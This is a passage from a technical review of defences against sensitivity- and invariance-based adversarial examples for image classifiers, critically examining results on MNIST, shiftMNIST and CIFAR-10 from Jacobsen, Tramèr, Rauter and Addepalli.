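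The theorem offers little protection against a deliberate attacker, because its second and third assumptions restrict the attack as well as the network. If an attacker can make a set of images that people label differently but that have identical logits, the logits do not contain all the label information in that set. At least one of the assumptions is then false, and training cannot prevent this.

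Information in the logits also does not guarantee correct answers. If the network scored every shifted 3 highest as an 8 and every shifted 8 highest as a 3, its logits would distinguish the two digits perfectly, but it would misclassify all of them.

### Independence cross-entropy on MNIST and shiftMNIST

The new loss did not reduce accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits. The test error was 0.38%, compared with 0.39% for the same network trained with cross-entropy. But the error of a classifier trained separately on the nuisance variables rose from 0.34% to 27.70%.

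The method left enough label information in the nuisance variables for a classifier to identify 72% of the digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a minimum amount of information, implies that at least 1.6 of the 3.32 bits of label information remained. Jacobsen's team is therefore generous in concluding that the method removed most of it, and the theorem's first assumption did not hold even on the test digits.

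Metameric sampling gave a more favourable result. After training with the new loss, swapping the nuisance variables changed a digit's style but left it recognisable as the same digit. The two results are compatible if the nuisance variables still contain clues about the digit but no longer control its shape. This evidence is a set of sample pictures, with no count of how often the procedure failed.

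The team also built shiftMNIST, a dataset in which every training image contains an extra clue to its class. In one version, the clue is a single pixel whose position encodes the digit, and the test images lack it. In the other, each digit has its own type of background texture during training, but the test images pair digits and textures at random. The networks made almost no errors on training images. Their errors on the shifted test images were:

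| Network and training loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| fi-RevNet, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| fi-RevNet, independence cross-entropy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The two fi-RevNets differ only in their training, so comparing them isolates the effect of the new loss. It reduced the error by 22 points when the pixel was missing and by 14 points when the textures were shuffled. The paper's headline improvements, about 38 and 28 points, are for the fi-RevNet trained with the new loss relative to the ResNet, so they also include the effect of changing the architecture, about 17 points in the pixel test and 14 in the texture test.

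An error of 34.7% is still very high for digits that have lost only one pixel, since the same type of network misclassifies less than 0.5% of digits when trained on ordinary MNIST. The new loss made the network use more of the digit's shape, but far less than it could have.

The texture test is harder because the texture is still present and usually indicates the wrong digit. When shapes and textures are paired at random, a network that used only texture would be wrong about 90% of the time, and the ResNet's error rate is close to that. Moving shape information into the logits does not determine which clue a network uses when the two disagree. Shape and texture always agreed during training, so the loss could not train the network to choose between them.

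shiftMNIST is a good test of whether a network relies on one clue and ignores another, but it does not measure resistance to an attacker. Rauter and colleagues point out that the 2018 paper does not report how the new loss affects robustness to sensitivity-based examples. The method also needs access to the nuisance variables, which ordinary networks do not provide.

### Rotating and shifting the training digits

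Tramèr and colleagues suggested a remedy that works with ordinary networks. In their constructed task, randomising the overly robust feature during training would make it useless, so the model would have to use the feature that determines the label. This requires knowing in advance which features don't matter, as people do for digits, where a small rotation or shift does not change the label.

They therefore combined adversarial training with these transformations. For each training digit, they tried ten random combinations of rotation and shift, ran a 40-step ℓ∞ attack on each, and trained the network on the most damaging result. This takes 400 attack steps per digit instead of 40. At radii of 0.25 and above, training converged only if they first trained the network to resist attacks at 0.2 and then gradually increased the radius.

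On the digits altered by up to 0.4, networks trained this way agreed with people more often than networks trained at the same radii without the transformations. This makes sense because the program altered each digit to be more like a rotated or shifted digit of another class, and training on rotated and shifted digits gives the network examples of these shapes with their correct labels.

The test may favour the method because, as Tramèr and colleagues say, the training attack mirrors the process that produced the altered digits. The improvement might be smaller for digits altered in another way. At large radii, even the networks trained with transformations agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

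One possible reason is that rotations and shifts leave many misleading features unchanged. For example, moving or slightly turning a digit hardly changes how many bright pixels it has, so this training would not stop a network from using the bright-pixel count to identify 8s. Varying stroke thickness might, but someone would have to think of every misleading feature in advance.

The transformations may be more useful for detecting when the radius is too large. Without them, the network trained at a radius of 0.4 looked successful, with 90% robust accuracy at that radius. When the transformations were added, robust accuracy fell as the radius grew. Tramèr and colleagues had expected this because large radii include changes of meaning. However, a sharp fall after adding harmless variation could also mean that the harder task needs a larger network or longer training.

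### Training on digits that people have relabelled

A more direct approach is to train the network on digits whose meaning has changed, together with their new labels. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) cites Gardner and colleagues' argument that such examples show where the correct boundary between classes lies. An original and its altered version are close together but on opposite sides of the boundary.

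Rauter and colleagues tried this with a small convolutional network on MNIST. They used 1,000 digits altered by the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues, 500 labeled by people and 500 labeled by the algorithm. They first trained one network normally and another on norm-bounded attacks with a radius of 0.3. They then trained both further on altered digits alone, once with each set of 500. In a separate experiment, they trained the normal network on 1,000 new norm-bounded attacks per round together with the 500 human-labeled digits.

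The table gives accuracy on ordinary test digits, on 100 digits under norm-bounded attack, and on 100 digits that a member of Tramèr's team altered by hand. For the hand-altered digits, the correct answer is the label people give.

| Training | Ordinary digits | Sensitivity-based | Invariance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Standard, then altered digits with algorithm labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
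| Adversarial, then altered digits with algorithm labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Standard, then altered digits with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds of example at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Simultaneous training gives the best balance. Compared with adversarial training, it raised accuracy on the hand-made digits by 13 points and lowered robust accuracy by 10. But its accuracy on the hand-made digits, 71.0%, is still below the 80.0% of the standard network, which was trained without any altered digits.

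Training on the two kinds in sequence worked less well. When the adversarially trained network was then trained on the altered digits, its accuracy on the hand-made ones rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, but its robust accuracy fell from 88.9% to 52.1%. It was probably losing what it had learned earlier, since the new data didn't train it to resist ordinary attacks.

### Why the algorithm's labels do harm

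Training on the algorithm's labels reduced both networks' accuracy on the hand-made digits to below 30%. Rauter and colleagues describe the algorithm's label as that of the "starting input". If this means the digit before alteration, training on successful alterations teaches the network the fault that the training is supposed to correct. If it means the digit that the algorithm aimed for, the many failed alterations get wrong labels.

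Wrong labels may not explain the whole effect, however. The standard network's accuracy on ordinary digits fell to 7.9%, below the roughly 10% it would get by always giving the same answer. Mislabelling half of 500 images would not normally do this, and the adversarially trained network kept 92.0% accuracy with the same labels, so something else may have gone wrong in the standard network's run. It is safer to conclude that the labels are unreliable than that using them always ruins a classifier's accuracy.

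### How much 500 training digits and 100 test digits can show

The differences between the main results are interesting but uncertain, because there were only 100 test images. If we treat the scores as independent samples, the margin of error is about 13 points for the 13-point improvement over adversarial training, about 10 for the 10-point loss of robust accuracy, and about 12 for the 9-point gap between simultaneous and standard training on the hand-made digits. The networks were tested on the same hand-made digits, so comparing their results digit by digit could be more precise, but the paper does not report this comparison. A single test on 100 images could not produce some of the paper's scores, such as 17.4% and 52.1%.

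The hand-made test set may also hide part of the difference. If it consists of the 50 digits altered at a radius of 0.3 and the 50 altered at 0.4, people gave a clear new label to only about 57 of them (13 and 44). A network that never changed its answer could then match people on the other 43 or so. If each network was right about all 43, standard training recognised 37 of the 57 relabelled digits, simultaneous training 28 and adversarial training 15. Reporting accuracy on the relabelled digits separately would show whether this happened.

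Training was also unstable. After 923 rounds, the simultaneously trained network scored 87% on norm-bounded attacks and 76% on the hand-made digits, but by the end these scores had fallen to 79% and 71%. The earlier scores would be a clear improvement on adversarial training, with almost no loss of robust accuracy, though choosing the best round from the test results makes a method look better than it is. Rauter and colleagues suggest stopping training early in future work, which would require a separate set of altered digits to decide when to stop.

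They also combine the two scores into one, weighted by the share ψ of attacks that are invariance-based:

combined robustness = ψ × (invariance-based accuracy) + (1 − ψ) × (sensitivity-based accuracy)

Simultaneous training does best when ψ is between 0.430 and 0.898. At an even mixture, it scores 75.0%, slightly above the 73.4% for adversarial training. But an attacker who can choose would use whichever kind of attack works better rather than a fixed mixture, so the lower of the two scores matters more. That lower score is 71.0% for simultaneous training, 57.9% for adversarial training and 0% for standard training.

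More altered digits might improve these results, since 500 is few compared with MNIST's 60,000 training images and a network could memorise them. But more data cannot remove the conflict over altered digits within the training radius, because adversarial training still requires the old label for them. A better version of simultaneous training would also need to shrink the radius around such digits.

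### Later methods and the missing test

The training method of Addepalli and colleagues relaxes this requirement for photographs. When an attack is strong enough that it may have changed the image's class, the network no longer learns to give exactly its original answer. The target is instead a mixture,

α f(x) + (1 − α) f(x + δ)

where f gives the network's class probabilities, x is the original photograph, and x + δ is a version under an attack at least as strong as the largest one used in training. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a frog a 90% probability of "frog" and the strongly attacked version only 30%. With α = 0.8, the target for "frog" is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. The network may therefore become less sure that it sees a frog, but it does not have to change its answer. In alternate steps, the program makes attacks that keep the photograph looking much the same, and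 the network learns to keep its answer on those.

The mixture had only a small effect. When the team set α to 1, which restores the original answer as the target, a ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 80.2% to 79.3%. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 51.4% to 50.6%, while at 16/255 it rose from 22.7% to 23.7%.

None of these scores measures invariance errors. Addepalli and colleagues say a model should ideally agree with people on images whose label changes, but they don't test this because such images are hard to label. They found the largest gains on high-contrast photographs, which rarely change class under attack, and conclude that their method improves resistance only to attacks that preserve the label. Low-contrast photographs could change class at smaller radii, so contrast might help set a separate radius for each image.

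Some more recent work aims to increase invariance instead. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) uses the term to mean making a network respond less to norm-bounded attacks. Such training might help with excessive sensitivity, but it does not train a network to detect changes in an image's meaning. As of October 2026, there seems to be no known image defence from 2024 or later with published results on both sensitivity-based and invariance-based adversarial examples.

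Rauter and colleagues recommend that papers on new defences report accuracy on invariance-based examples. This would take very little work for MNIST, because altered digits labelled by people are already public. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, researchers would probably have to create and label a comparable set of photographs first.
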